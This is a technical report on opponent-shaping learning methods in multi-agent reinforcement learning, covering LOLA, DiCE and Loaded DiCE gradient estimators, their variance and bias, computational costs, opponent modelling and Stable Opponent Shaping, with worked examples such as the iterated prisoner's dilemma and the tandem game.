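Foerster and colleagues gave this formula in 2017. It is exact in expectation if the players choose their actions independently given what they have observed. In the IPD, one entry pairs player 1's parameter for cooperating after cooperation with player 2's parameter for cooperating. This entry is positive if player 2 earns more in episodes where it cooperated unusually often and player 1 also answered cooperation with cooperation unusually often. It measures how much player 1's reciprocity increases player 2's gain from cooperating.

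A reward can't depend on later actions, so the estimator can multiply each reward by only the scores accumulated up to that round. This reduces the noise without changing the expectation. Foerster and colleagues used this version, and their sampled update multiplies the estimated matrix by a separate estimate of ∇₂V₁ = E[R₁S₂].

### Why the ordinary surrogate loss drops the shaping term

Programmers rarely write out these gradients by hand. They give an automatic-differentiation library a function whose derivative is the estimator they want. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) introduced the general recipe for such functions, known as surrogate losses. For player 2 the surrogate is the sampled return times the sum of the log-probabilities of player 2's actions,

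R̂₂ × Σ log π₂(action),

where the hat marks a fixed number. Differentiating once in θ₂ gives R̂₂S₂, which is correct. Differentiating the result in θ₁ gives zero, because S₂ contains only player 2's policy and R̂₂ is a constant. The true return does depend on θ₁, through the probability of each episode, but the surrogate no longer contains that probability.

The library reports no error. An agent that forecasts player 2's step this way still evaluates its return at the forecast parameters, but its gradient omits its own influence on them. It is in effect a LookAhead agent, which anticipates player 2's step but does not shape it.

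One can instead treat the first gradient estimate as a new cost and build a second surrogate around it. For a single look-ahead step this recovers the mixed block. It requires a fresh construction for every further derivative, though, and it fails when the cost itself depends on the parameters. In the DiCE paper, Foerster and colleagues show this with a single random variable x that equals 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise. The cost is 1 − θ if x = 1 and 1 + θ if x = 0, so its expected value is

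θ(1 − θ) + (1 − θ)(1 + θ) = 1 + θ − 2θ².

The second derivative is −4 everywhere, but the repeated surrogate gives −2. The correct calculation contains the product of the cost's slope and the score twice, once from each order of differentiation, and each copy averages −2. Freezing the sampled cost removes one copy. This error matters to any method that uses curvature to choose its step. With the correct value, Newton's method reaches the stationary point at θ = 1/4 in one step. With −2, its step is twice as long, so it lands equally far on the other side of that point and returns to where it started on the next step.

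The example concerns a second derivative in a single player's parameter. LOLA needs such derivatives once it looks more than one step ahead, because player 2's second step depends on its parameter's value after the first. Costs that depend on the parameters are also common. For example, many algorithms add a bonus for keeping a policy random, and this bonus depends on the policy's parameters.

### DiCE

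DiCE, the "infinitely differentiable Monte Carlo estimator", replaces the chain of surrogates with one objective that a library can differentiate any number of times. It relies on the stop-gradient function, which returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero. Let τ be the sum of the log-probabilities of a set of actions. The DiCE operator is

□ = exp(τ − stopgrad(τ)).

It has two properties:

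- Its value is always 1, because the two terms in the exponent are equal.
- Its derivative is □ × ∇τ, the operator itself times the score of those actions.

The objective multiplies each reward by the operator for all actions up to that round:

Σ γᵗ □(actions up to round t) rₜ.

Before differentiation, this expression evaluates to the sampled return. Each differentiation multiplies by a score, as in the derivation by hand, and keeps □ so that it can be differentiated again. If r is player 2's reward in some round, differentiating □r in θ₂ gives □rS₂, and differentiating again in θ₁ gives □rS₁S₂ᵀ, where both scores are taken up to that round. Since □ equals 1, this is the term in the 2017 formula. In the example with x, the operator keeps both copies of the product and gives −4.

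Foerster and colleagues proved that DiCE gives unbiased estimates of derivatives of every order. They also compared its estimates with exact derivatives for fixed policies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. With 100,000 samples, the correlation was 0.999 for the gradient and 0.97 for the Hessian.

### LOLA-DiCE

With such an objective, an agent no longer needs the Taylor expansion or a hand-derived second-order term. LOLA-DiCE updates player 1 as follows:

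1. Copy player 2's parameters.
2. Play a batch of episodes between player 1 and the copy, and move the copy one step up the gradient of player 2's DiCE objective. Keep track of how this step depends on θ₁. Repeat for K look-ahead steps.
3. Play a new batch between player 1 and the updated copy.
4. Differentiate player 1's DiCE objective on the new batch, including through the copy's parameters, and take a step in θ₁.

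Player 1 forecasts player 2's learning in the inner steps and makes its own actual update in the outer step. With K = 1, this is a sampled form of exact LOLA. Larger values of K let player 1 forecast several learning steps, but require more memory and more simulated play.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA-DiCE on the iterated prisoner's dilemma in 2018, with episodes of 150 rounds, batches of 64 episodes, a look-ahead rate of 1 and five runs. The agents learned to cooperate. The original sampled LOLA did not learn stably at this batch size, since it needs batches of about 4,000 episodes.

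The operator alone cannot explain this saving, because for a single look-ahead step it produces the same estimate of the mixed block from each episode as the 2017 formula. The two algorithms also differ in that LOLA-DiCE has the anticipation term and samples fresh episodes after the opponent's forecast step. The experiment does not separate these effects.

A batch size of 64 is also not safe in general. In *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021) reran LOLA-DiCE on the IPD with ten random seeds. It failed with 128 episodes for the opponent's forecast step and succeeded with 1,024. The quality of the outer gradient mattered too. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* reports that LOLA-DiCE often ended in constant defection with recurrent policies that see the whole history of play, but attributes this more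 to the policies' parameterisation than to the estimator.

### How noisy the estimate is

A toy example constructed for this report shows why the batches have to be so large. Two players each flip a fair coin in each of T rounds, and each player's parameter is the log-odds of heads. Every flip contributes +1/2 or −1/2 to the player's score. The return is always 1, so all true derivatives are zero and any nonzero estimate is noise.

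The first-order estimate from one episode is S₁, a sum of T independent terms with variance 1/4 each, so its variance is T/4. The mixed estimate is S₁S₂. Because the two scores are independent and have mean zero, the variance of their product is the product of their variances, (T/4)². At T = 100, the two estimates have variances of 25 and 625. Averaging N episodes divides the variance by N, so a standard error of 0.1 requires 2,500 episodes for the gradient and 62,500 for the mixed derivative.

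Matching rewards to earlier actions helps. Suppose the return arrives in instalments of 1/T per round, and the estimator multiplies each instalment only by the scores up to that round:

| How the return enters at T = 100 | Variance, gradient | Variance, mixed derivative | Episodes for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole return times all scores | 25 | 625 | 2,500 and 62,500 |
| Instalments times earlier scores | 8.5 | 106 | about 850 and 10,600 |
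| Return minus a baseline of 1 | 0 | 0 | one episode each |

The last row uses a baseline, a number that the estimator subtracts from the return. The baseline doesn't bias either estimate, because S₁ and S₁S₂ᵀ both average zero. The product averages zero even in a game with memory, where the players respond to each other, because the formula for the mixed derivative must give zero when the return is constant.

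Here the baseline removes all the noise because the return never varies. In a real game it removes only the noise that comes from the return's average size, but that part can be very large. Two defectors in the IPD with γ = 0.96 each receive a return of about −50 over a long episode. Without a baseline, the variance of the estimate scales with the square of that return, about 2,500, even though the return may differ by only a few points between episodes.

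Results from meta-learning, where researchers also differentiate through a learning step, show how many episodes it can take to estimate the second-order term. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) trains a starting policy to perform well after a small amount of further learning on a new task. In *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Beikmohammadi, Khirirat and Magnússon (2026) used MAML to train a navigation policy with 360 parameters. Ten episodes were enough for each of the two gradients in the update. The median return stayed near 0.2 with up to 200 episodes for the Hessian, then rose to 0.39 with 500 and 1.51 with 1,000, though four of the ten runs with 1,000 episodes still failed to train well. A version without the Hessian reached 1.73.

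That result concerns the second derivative in one agent's own parameters, and its workaround of dropping the Hessian does not work for LOLA. Without the Hessian, MAML still has an ordinary gradient at the adapted policy that points in a useful direction, whereas removing LOLA's mixed block removes the shaping term.

### Baselines that reach the mixed block

Foerster and colleagues found DiCE's baseline essential for accurate gradients. They subtract it through terms of the form (1 − □)b, where each operator □ contains one action. Each term has the value zero and reduces the noise in first-derivative estimates. But each action belongs to one player, so each term depends on only that player's parameters, and its mixed derivative with respect to both players' parameters is zero. As the formula is written, the baseline therefore does not reduce the noise in the mixed second derivatives that LOLA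 adds.

Later baselines for higher derivatives can leave a similar gap. *Storchastic* (2021) shows that when two random choices share a parameter but do not influence each other, an earlier any-order baseline misses the product of their scores. Simultaneous moves in a game have this structure. To fix this, *Storchastic* uses a baseline that accounts for every random choice earlier in a fixed ordering, whether or not it influences the current one.

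Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster (2019), in *Loaded DiCE*, rewrote the objective itself. DiCE attaches to each reward all the actions that came before it. The most effective methods for reducing noise in first derivatives work the other way round, attaching to each action an estimate of all the reward that comes after. To get from one form to the other, write each reward as a difference of successive reward totals, rₜ = Rₜ − γRₜ₊₁, where Rₜ is the discounted reward from round t onwards. Collecting the terms that contain Rₜ gives

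Σ γᵗ [□(actions up to t) − □(actions before t)] Rₜ

plus a constant. The bracket has the value zero, but its derivatives isolate what the action in round t adds. One can now replace Rₜ by the advantage Aₜ, the expected future reward after the chosen action minus the expected future reward before the choice. The derivatives remain correct on average at every order if the advantages are correct.

When two players move simultaneously, the mixed derivative of the bracket contains every pair of scores, one from each player, in which the later score comes from round t. If Aₜ is the advantage of the joint action, the baseline applies to all of these pairs, including the pair in which both scores come from round t.

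The advantages usually come from a learned value function, whose errors bias the result. Farquhar and colleagues therefore let the user choose how to weight sampled rewards, which are noisy but unbiased, against the learned values. A second setting, λ, reduces the influence of earlier actions by giving an action k rounds before the current one a weight of λᵏ. The estimator keeps every dependence when λ = 1 and only the current round when λ = 0. In the latter case it resembles low-variance curvature (LVC), a 2018 estimator that drops the products of scores from different rounds and is therefore unbiased for first derivatives but not for higher ones.

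Farquhar and colleagues measured both effects in small random environments with five states and four actions, where they could calculate the true derivatives. Given the exact value function, Loaded DiCE needed far fewer episodes to approach the true first, second and third derivatives than DiCE did, with or without a simple baseline. LVC had low variance but converged to wrong values for the higher derivatives. Lowering λ generally reduced variance and increased bias in the higher derivatives, with occasional exceptions at third order, and left first derivatives unchanged. In two MAML tasks with a simulated running robot, λ = 1 was too noisy. In one of them, the robot learned noticeably faster with a small non-zero λ but reached a similar final level.

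These tests involved single agents, and a low λ could do much more harm in opponent shaping, because reciprocity works across rounds. In the simplified IPD used above to derive tit-for-tat, the whole mixed derivative comes from pairing player 2's score in one round with player 1's score in the next. Pairs from the same round cancel on average, because the two players' moves contribute separately to player 2's reward. Loaded DiCE therefore multiplies the shaping term by λ in that game, so λ = 0.5 halves the term and λ = 0 leaves the agent with no incentive to reciprocate. Liu and colleagues improved performance in several Atari games by using LVC to tune a single agent's learning settings, but their results are not evidence that LVC would do as well in the IPD.

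Loaded DiCE is still used for shaping. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) trains "manipulator" agents to steer what other agents learn, for example towards behaviour that exposes a partner's weaknesses without sabotaging the game. Training the manipulators requires differentiating through one or more learning steps of the agents they steer, so they need Loaded DiCE. The other agents use an ordinary surrogate loss.

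### Bias from multiplying estimates

Even if the estimate of each factor in the shaping term is correct on average, the product of the estimates may not be. In the coin game, the true gradient is zero, and so is its square. But the average gradient estimate over 64 episodes usually differs slightly from zero, and squaring it makes the error positive whatever its sign. At T = 100, the squared estimate averages 25/64, or about 0.39. Multiplying the averages of two separate batches instead gives a product that averages zero, because their errors are independent.

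In general, the excess is the covariance of the two single-episode estimates divided by the number of episodes N. LOLA multiplies R₂S₁S₂ᵀ by R₁S₂. Within one episode the product is R₁R₂|S₂|²S₁, and by the score-function formula its average is

∇₁E[R₁R₂|S₂|²].

A LOLA agent that uses one batch for both factors therefore has an unintended bias, with weight 1/N, towards episodes in which the product of the two returns is large. With the usual IPD payoffs, both returns are negative, and the product of the average rewards is 4 under mutual defection and 1 under mutual cooperation, so without a baseline the bias can favour defection. The factor |S₂|² grows with episode length and the number of parameters, so a long game with a large network needs a correspondingly larger batch to keep the bias small.

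Separate batches remove this covariance. Beikmohammadi and colleagues use one batch for the learning step, another for the Hessian and a third for the gradient after the step. LOLA-DiCE draws a new batch for the outer gradient, but it uses the same inner batch to move the opponent's copy and to estimate how that move depends on θ₁, so some correlation remains.

Using three batches still leaves another bias. The agent needs its gradient at the opponent's expected new parameters, but it evaluates the gradient at parameters that contain sampling error. Averaging a curved function over such errors does not give its value at the average point, a problem Liu and colleagues call compositional bias. Their upper bound on this bias scales inversely with the square root of the inner batch size and grows with the number of look-ahead steps, since every step adds error. For a single step, Beikmohammadi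 and colleagues proved a tighter bound that scales inversely with the batch size, because errors in opposite directions cancel to first order. In the IPD, Liu and colleagues improved LOLA-DiCE by reusing earlier episodes for the forecast, reweighted to account for the change in policies. This enlarges the batch without new play, but the reweighting adds noise if the old policies differ too much from the current ones.

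### Does the opponent take an expected step or a sampled one?

All of this assumes that LOLA is right to target the opponent's expected gradient step. A real opponent learns from a finite batch, so its step is noisy. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (Vuorio, Beck and colleagues, 2022) argues that DiCE-style estimators are biased because they differentiate the expected update rather than the sampled update that a learner performs.

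For a learner that takes sampled steps, the derivative has a different form. Let D be the batch of N episodes from which player 2 learns, and let ĝ(D) be its estimated gradient. Once D is given, ĝ does not depend on θ₁, which is why the surrogate loss gave zero. Player 1 influences the step only by changing which episodes are likely to end up in D. Applied to opponent shaping, the correction that Vuorio and colleagues describe becomes

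E[S₁(D) V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + ηĝ(D))],

where S₁(D) is the sum of player 1's scores over the whole batch. Player 1 plays a batch, lets player 2 learn from it, sees how well things go afterwards and reinforces the earlier actions accordingly. No second derivative appears. COALA-PG, a later method for shaping over many learning steps, also avoids second derivatives by this route.

The disagreement matters less for small steps. Expanding the expression in η gives LOLA's shaping term as the first contribution, and the two targets differ only at order η². But LOLA's look-ahead rates are often large, and its opponents' batches can be small, so the choice of target can affect the result. Liu and colleagues measure bias against a different learner than Vuorio and colleagues do. They take the expected step as their target, so they count DiCE as unbiased in LOLA for the same reason that Vuorio and colleagues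 reject it.

Estimating the sampled target accurately takes many samples because the variance of S₁(D), which sums scores from all N episodes, grows with the opponent's batch size. In the coin game with 64 episodes of 100 rounds, this variance is 1,600. When the opponent uses more data, the player trying to shape it therefore gets a noisier estimate, unless that player averages over more such batches.

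Vuorio and colleagues tested the estimators on a simpler problem, choosing an early and a late learning rate for an agent that learns which of several options gives the most reward. From nine starting points, the corrected estimator converged to the same optimum as a brute-force calculation, while DiCE moved away from it. But the corrected estimator had a variance several orders of magnitude higher than the crudest alternative, which ignores the correction and looks only one step ahead. In a harder grid-world task, the correction made learning very slow when the estimator covered many steps.

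### Perturbation and clipping

Another way to avoid second derivatives is to perturb the parameters at random. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Policy Optimization via Zeroth-Order Estimation* (2025) does this for a class of control problems. The algorithm adds a random perturbation to a policy, takes a learning step from the perturbed policy, and measures the result. Multiplying each result by its perturbation and averaging estimates the meta-gradient. A LOLA agent could do the same by perturbing θ₁ and simulating the opponent's response. Each perturbation needs its own simulated learning step, and the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, as Vuorio and colleagues note of the related evolution strategies.

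Perturbations are much less attractive for estimating the second derivatives themselves. The variance bound in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) grows at least quadratically with the number of parameters, even with the best baseline. When noise in the measured results dominates, halving the perturbation size multiplies the bound by 16.

Researchers who keep the second-order term with large networks often limit its size. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) estimates its corrections for agents' learning with DiCE, then shortens any correction longer than the ordinary policy gradient. This prevents a single bad batch from moving the policy far off course, but it does not make the correction's direction more accurate. If noise dominates the estimate, the agent takes a limited step in a largely random direction.

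## Computation, memory and access to the opponent

A LOLA agent can compute the shaping term without building the full matrix of mixed second derivatives, ∇₂₁V₂. If each player's policy has 100,000 parameters, that matrix has 10¹⁰ entries and fills 40 GB at 4 bytes each. Computing the shaping term directly takes only a few times as long as computing an ordinary gradient. Memory becomes a constraint when agents forecast several learning steps. The hardest requirement to meet outside a laboratory is information about the opponent.

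### A vector product in place of the matrix

In the shaping term, η (∇₂₁V₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁, the matrix appears only multiplied by a vector. Player 1 can compute that product directly:

1. Compute v = stopgrad(∇₂V₁), the slopes of its own return in player 2's parameters, and treat them as fixed numbers.
2. Compute player 2's gradient, ∇₂V₂, keeping track of how it depends on θ₁, and take the inner product s = v · ∇₂V₂.
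3. Differentiate s in θ₁.

Since v is fixed, the derivative of s is (∇₂₁V₂)ᵀv, and since s is a single number, the last step is an ordinary gradient computation. Each vector takes up 0.4 MB. In the earlier example with V₁ = −x²/2 + y and V₂ = xy − y²/2, v is 1 and s is x − y. The derivative of s with respect to x is 1, which gives the shaping term η, as before.

If player 1 leaves out the stop-gradient, the last step also differentiates ∇₂V₁, which adds the anticipation term. The original update and the version with the restored term therefore differ by one function call.

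Estimating the second-order term from sampled play doesn't require forming the mixed-derivative matrix either. In the 2017 estimator, each episode contributes R₂S₁(S₂ · v), which is player 1's score, S₁, multiplied by the number R₂(S₂ · v). With automatic differentiation, player 2's objective must preserve the mixed derivative, as DiCE does.

The product requires no more computation than a Hessian-vector product, which multiplies a function's full Hessian by a vector. Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues, in *How to compute Hessian-vector products?*, a 2024 article on ICLR Blogposts, timed this operation on three image and language networks and concluded that it takes two to four times as long as computing a gradient and uses two to three times as much memory. *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (2019) gives a typical upper limit of five times a gradient's time, and *Mathematical Foundations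 of Deep Learning* (2026) estimates that the operation takes about as much computation as 12 evaluations of the function itself. None of these ratios grows with the number of parameters.

A LOLA agent also needs the gradient of V₁, but one pass gives both ∇₁V₁ and ∇₂V₁. With exact returns, its update should therefore take roughly three to five times as long as a naive learner's. In sampled play, LOLA-DiCE with one look-ahead step also needs two batches of episodes per update instead of one.

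### The memory of unrolled steps

Libraries usually compute gradients in reverse mode. They evaluate the function, store every intermediate value, and then work backwards through the stored values. For an agent that looks K steps ahead, this covers the whole chain of forecast steps

θ₂⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = θ₂⁽ᵏ⁾ + η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂⁽ᵏ⁾).

The backward pass starts from u = ∇₂V₁ at the last forecast. At each step it adds η (∇₂₁V₂)ᵀu to player 1's gradient and then replaces u with u + η ∇₂₂V₂u, evaluating both second derivatives at that step's parameters. The second product accounts for how a change in one forecast step affects later steps. A single Hessian-vector product of V₂ gives both products, so time grows in proportion to the number of steps K. Memory also grows in proportion to K unless measures are taken to limit it.

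The intermediate values take up far more space than the parameters. In the Coin Game, *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* used 2,000 parallel episodes of 50 rounds and recurrent networks with 64 hidden units. Storing one number per unit for every round of every episode takes about 26 MB, and a recurrent network needs several such sets. Its parameters take up about 0.1 MB. The paper reports that limited memory forced a trade-off between the number of look-ahead steps and the batch size, and suggests that noise from smaller batches may be why further look-ahead steps did not help in the Coin Game. One training run in this game took about a day on one graphics processor.

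Gradient checkpointing saves memory by storing only the parameters and the optimiser's state at the start of each forecast step. During the backward pass, the program recomputes the intermediate values one step at a time. If each step needs memory A for its intermediate values and P for the parameters and optimiser's state, the total for K steps falls from K(A + P) to about A + KP. With A = 26 MB, P = 0.1 MB and ten steps, that is 27 MB instead of 261 MB. The recomputation adds roughly one forward evaluation per step. In sampled play, it must reuse the recorded actions, because new episodes would have different derivatives.

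The program can save more memory by computing each second-order product differently. The three-step recipe above runs reverse mode twice. Because mixed second derivatives are symmetric, the same product is also the rate at which ∇₁V₂ changes as θ₂ moves in the direction v. Forward mode, which follows the effect of one small change through a calculation as it runs, can compute this rate without storing the intermediate values of the inner backward pass. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) lists four ways to combine the two modes, of which only forward mode applied twice needs a separate pass for every parameter.

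Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, applied forward-over-reverse differentiation to unrolled learning. They differentiated through two, four or eight training steps of language models with 57 to 306 million parameters, always with checkpointing on. Memory for intermediate values fell by about 75% in 80% of the configurations, and by over 90% in the best cases. Running time fell by a median of 12% and a maximum of 25%.

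Kemaev and colleagues tested the technique on tasks that included learning a good starting point and learning how much weight to give each training example, but not on games. It should carry over to LOLA, whose backward pass has the same structure, with θ₁ in place of the quantities they learned. The small policies common in opponent shaping may benefit less, because the savings grew with the number of network layers. For single Hessian-vector products, Dagréou and colleagues found no difference in memory between the combinations once the JAX library had compiled the code.

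### More players and higher derivatives

With n players, an agent has n − 1 opponents to shape. Its shaping term becomes a sum over them,

η Σⱼ (∇ⱼ₁Vⱼ)ᵀ ∇ⱼV₁,

with one second-order product for each. If all n players use LOLA, a round of learning takes n(n − 1) products: 2 for two players and 90 for ten.

Simulated play can add further computation. The n-player algorithm in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* uses a separate batch for each of the K steps it forecasts for each opponent, holding the other opponents fixed. Each step the agent takes therefore requires (n − 1)K + 1 batches, or 19 with ten players and K = 2. Some of these batches are avoidable, since one batch of joint play could serve for every opponent's first forecast step. The paper left experiments with more than two players to future work. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based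 Opponent Shaping*, still describe existing shaping methods as typically restricted to two players.

An agent that models its opponent as another LOLA learner needs third derivatives. For the networks above, the full array of these derivatives would have 10¹⁵ entries. Vector products again avoid building the array, but each further order multiplies the computing time by a constant factor and makes the sampled estimates even noisier. Foerster and colleagues tried third-order terms only in the IPD with exact returns.

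LOLA can run in very large populations if each agent interacts with only one other at a time. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 200,000 LOLA agents for thousands of learning steps in seconds on a consumer graphics card. At each step they paired the whole population at random for a single round of a symmetric game with two or three actions. Each policy had one parameter per action, so they could write the own-gradient, anticipation and shaping terms as short matrix formulas and compute every pair's update in one batch. Because each agent has only one partner per step, computation grows with the population size n rather than n². They attribute the speed mainly to batching. A batched version that used automatic differentiation was slower but might extend to games with several rounds.

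In one game, the stag hunt, a hunter who goes for a hare always gets 1, two who go for a stag together get more than 1 each, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Starting from policies centred on even odds of choosing stag or hare, a population of naive learners came to hunt hares, while a population of LOLA learners came to hunt stags. These results do not apply to tit-for-tat, because the agents play single rounds and have no memory. An agent is also unlikely to meet the same partner again soon, so any benefit from influencing that partner has to reach the agent through the population as a whole.

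### What LOLA needs to know

Computing the update takes several pieces of information about player 2 and the game:

| Information | Where LOLA uses it | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2's parameters | Every derivative, and player 2's score S₂ | A model fitted to its actions |
| Player 2's payoffs | The return V₂ | Observed or assumed rewards |
| Player 2's learning rule | The form of the forecast step | An assumed naive gradient step |
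| Player 2's step size | The look-ahead rate η | A value chosen by trial |
| The rules of the game | Simulated play against the forecast opponent | A learned model of the environment |

The original sampled LOLA update does not require a simulator, because it estimates every term from actual play at the current parameters. LOLA-DiCE requires one because it samples play against the opponent's predicted policy after a learning step the opponent has not yet taken.

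In practice, an agent can assume a learning rule and step size for its opponent without knowing the true ones. Even in experiments that gave agents full access to each other, LOLA-DiCE agents forecast a plain gradient step while their opponents used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step. The worked example also showed that the opponent's true step size is not always the best η.

A mistake about the opponent's payoffs can do more damage. Suppose player 1 in that example believes that V₂ = xy − y²/2, when the true return is −xy − y²/2. This error reverses the sign of the mixed second derivative. Player 1 still settles at x = η, expecting y to rise, but player 2 moves to y = −η. Player 1's return is then −η − η²/2, or −1.5 at η = 1, whereas a naive learner would get zero.

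### Modelling the opponent

If player 2's parameters are hidden, player 1 can estimate them from behaviour. Foerster and colleagues used maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed actions most probable:

θ̂₂ = argmax Σ log π₂(action | situation).

The estimate then replaces θ₂ throughout the update. For a memory-one policy, player 1 can compute it by counting. If player 2 cooperated in 30 of the 100 rounds that followed mutual cooperation, the estimated probability is 0.3 and the corresponding parameter is ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85. Estimates are poor for situations that seldom arise. For instance, once both players mostly defect, player 1 sees little of how player 2 responds to cooperation. Player 2 also keeps learning, so old observations go out of date. Foerster and colleagues therefore kept refitting the model to the most recent play, which leaves less data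 for each estimate.

Neural networks pose a further problem, because many sets of weights produce the same behaviour. Foerster and colleagues give the example of reordering the units in a layer along with their connections. Reordering alone would not change LOLA's update, since it only shuffles the terms of the inner products, but differences in scale do. Suppose player 2's log-odds of cooperating are the product ab of two weights. The shaping term is then proportional to a² + b², which is 2 when a = b = 1 and 4.25 when a = 2 and b = 0.5, although both pairs give identical behaviour. Player 1 cannot determine which pair player 2 has by observing play at fixed weights.

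In the 2017 Coin Game experiment, opponent modelling lowered the share of own-colour coins from about 80% to 60% and made learning less stable. Foerster and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimated parameters, which add noise and bias to the update. The exact percentages may be unreliable because the original code had bugs. One bug always awarded a coin to the red agent when both agents reached it together, and *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* calls the results irreproducible for this reason.

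That paper also separates the two sources of error. In a memory-one IPD, it gave LOLA agents models that matched the opponent's policy perfectly and varied only how the policy was parameterized. With the usual log-odds, or with a neural network, the agents learned to reciprocate. With linear combinations of the log-odds, they mostly defected, and cooperated only 23% of the time even after mutual cooperation. LOLA can therefore fail even when it perfectly predicts what the opponent will do next, although the neural network result shows that it can also succeed with parameters that differ from the opponent's.

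The proximal variant, POLA, is less sensitive to this choice. With fitted models, its agents did about as well as with direct access in an IPD where policies could use the full history, and slightly worse in the Coin Game. However, these models had plenty of data, since each agent observed 400,000 episodes of its opponent's play between rounds of policy updates.

In small games, far less data can be enough. In the 2026 tournament by Lee and colleagues, matches lasted 20 rounds and the agents updated after each match. LOLA with a fitted opponent model had both payoff matrices and treated every opponent as a naive learner. It averaged 1.96 points per round in the IPD, slightly more than the 1.91 of M-FOS, a later shaping method that had direct access to its opponents' policies. Most of the other entrants were not naive learners, so a wrong assumption about the learning rule did not prevent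 a good score. But the opponent models were memory-one, the games had only two actions, and the Coin Game tournament did not include this version of LOLA.

### Where such access is realistic

LOLA's requirements are easiest to meet when one developer trains all the agents in simulation, because the developer then has every agent's parameters, rewards and learning rule, and can run as many episodes as the budget allows. Most experiments so far have been done this way. The trained policies may later play against unfamiliar opponents, but they no longer need their opponents' parameters if they have stopped learning.

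Access is much less likely between agents that belong to different parties. Foerster and colleagues mention a fleet of autonomous cars, whose operator periodically retrains the driving policy on data from the road, as a natural setting for learning in batches. The operator would know everything LOLA needs about its own cars. It would have to infer the policies of a competitor's cars from their driving, and could only guess at the competitor's objectives and training schedule. Publishing a network's weights would reveal the policy but not the objectives or training schedule. A competitor that expects others to steer its learning also has a reason to keep all three secret.

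Some later methods use information about opponents only during an initial training phase. Lee and colleagues trained an update rule against a range of simulated opponents and then froze it. In the matrix games, the frozen rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and both players' moves. A LOLA agent, by contrast, needs its information about the opponent at every update.

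## Why LOLA leaves equilibria, and Stable Opponent Shaping

Two LOLA agents can move away from an equilibrium and settle at a point where both have higher losses, even with exact derivatives and full access to each other's parameters. In 2018, Letcher and colleagues traced this to the shaping term and proposed Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), which reduces the term's weight when it could prevent convergence.

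### The update in vector form

Letcher and colleagues write the updates of all players as a single vector. They work with losses, keep the anticipation term, and use one number α as both step size and look-ahead rate. The players move by θ ← θ − α·LOLA, where

LOLA = (I − αH_o)ξ − αχ.

Here ξ is the simultaneous gradient, which stacks each player's loss gradient in its own parameters. I is the identity matrix, and H_o contains the mixed blocks of the game Hessian. The product −αH_oξ collects the anticipation terms, and χ (chi) collects the shaping terms. For two players,

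χ₁ = (∇₂₁L₂)ᵀ ∇₂L₁

χ₂ = (∇₁₂L₁)ᵀ ∇₁L₂.

With more players, each entry is a sum over the opponents.

At a fixed point of the game, ξ is zero, so the first part of the update is zero. The second part can be nonzero because χ₁ contains ∇₂L₁, the slope of player 1's loss in player 2's parameters. Player 1 does not control those parameters, so no equilibrium condition sets that slope to zero. If χ is nonzero at a Nash equilibrium, two LOLA agents that start exactly there take a step of α²χ away from it.

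In two kinds of game, χ is zero wherever ξ is zero, so equilibria remain fixed points of LOLA. In two-player zero-sum games, χ equals −H_oᵀξ, and in games where all players share one loss, χ equals H_oξ. Letcher proved that LOLA converges locally to stable fixed points in both classes. The problem arises when players' interests partly conflict, which is the case LOLA was designed for.

If only player 1 uses LOLA and player 2 is naive, learning can stop at a point that is neither a Nash nor a Stackelberg equilibrium, as *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) points out. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the best outcome player 1 can get by committing first and letting player 2 respond. In the earlier equipment-spending example, the Nash equilibrium is at x = 0, the Stackelberg equilibrium is at x = 1, and a LOLA player stops at x = η.

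Leaving an equilibrium can benefit both players. Letcher modifies the spiralling game to L₁ = xy − y and L₂ = −xy + x. The added terms depend only on the other player's parameter, so they do not change ξ, and the origin remains a stable fixed point with both losses at zero. They do change χ, which is (1, 1) at the origin. With α = 0.1, two LOLA agents settle near x = −0.08 and y = 0.12, where their losses are about −0.12 and −0.07. (The thesis has an algebra slip in the value of y, but its conclusion that both players gain is correct.)

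### The tandem game

Letcher and colleagues' tandem game shows the opposite outcome. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and pedal with forces x and y, where a negative force means pedalling backwards. The bicycle moves smoothly only if x is close to −y, but each rider prefers to pedal forwards:

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x

L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y.

Let s = x + y. Both entries of ξ are 2(s − 1), so every point with s = 1 is a fixed point. The game Hessian has 2 in every entry and eigenvalues 4 and 0, so all of these points are stable. The average of the two losses is s² − s, which is zero at s = 1.

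Both entries of χ are 4s, which is 4 at each stable fixed point. Putting the pieces together, each player's LOLA direction is

2(s − 1) − 4α(s − 1) − 4αs = 2[(1 − 4α)s − (1 − 2α)].

This is zero at

s = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α).

At α = 0.1, s is 4/3 and the average loss is 4/9. Both players make the same update, so x − y never changes and only s moves. Each round of learning multiplies the distance of s from its resting value by

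1 − 4α(1 − 4α) = 1 − 4α + 16α².

This factor is below 1 only if α is below 1/4. It is smallest at α = 1/8, where it equals 0.75. At α = 1/4, s has no resting value and grows by 0.5 in every round.

The following table compares the variants at α = 0.1. The values for exact LOLA use a formula from Hutter, and the rest follow from the algebra above.

| Both players use | Resting value of x + y | Average loss | Factor per round |
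|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| LookAhead | 1 | 0 | 0.68 |
| LOLA as first published | 1.25 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
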